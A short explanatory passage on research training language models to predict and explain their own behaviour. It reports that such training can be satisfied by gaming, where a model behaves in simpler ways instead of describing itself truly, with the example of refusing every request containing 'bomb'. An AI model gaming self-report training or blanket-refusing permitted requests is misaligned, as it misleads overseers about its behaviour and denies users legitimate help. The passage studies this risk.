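Karvonen and colleagues trained some models on the results of thousands of such experiments, and the models became better at predicting whether an edit would change their own behaviour, even for kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. Training them to write explanations in their own words had weaker and mixed results. This kind of training rewards a match between what a model says about its behaviour and what it does. A model can improve the match by describing its behaviour more accurately, or by behaving in a way that is easier to describe, for instance by refusing every request that contains the word "bomb".
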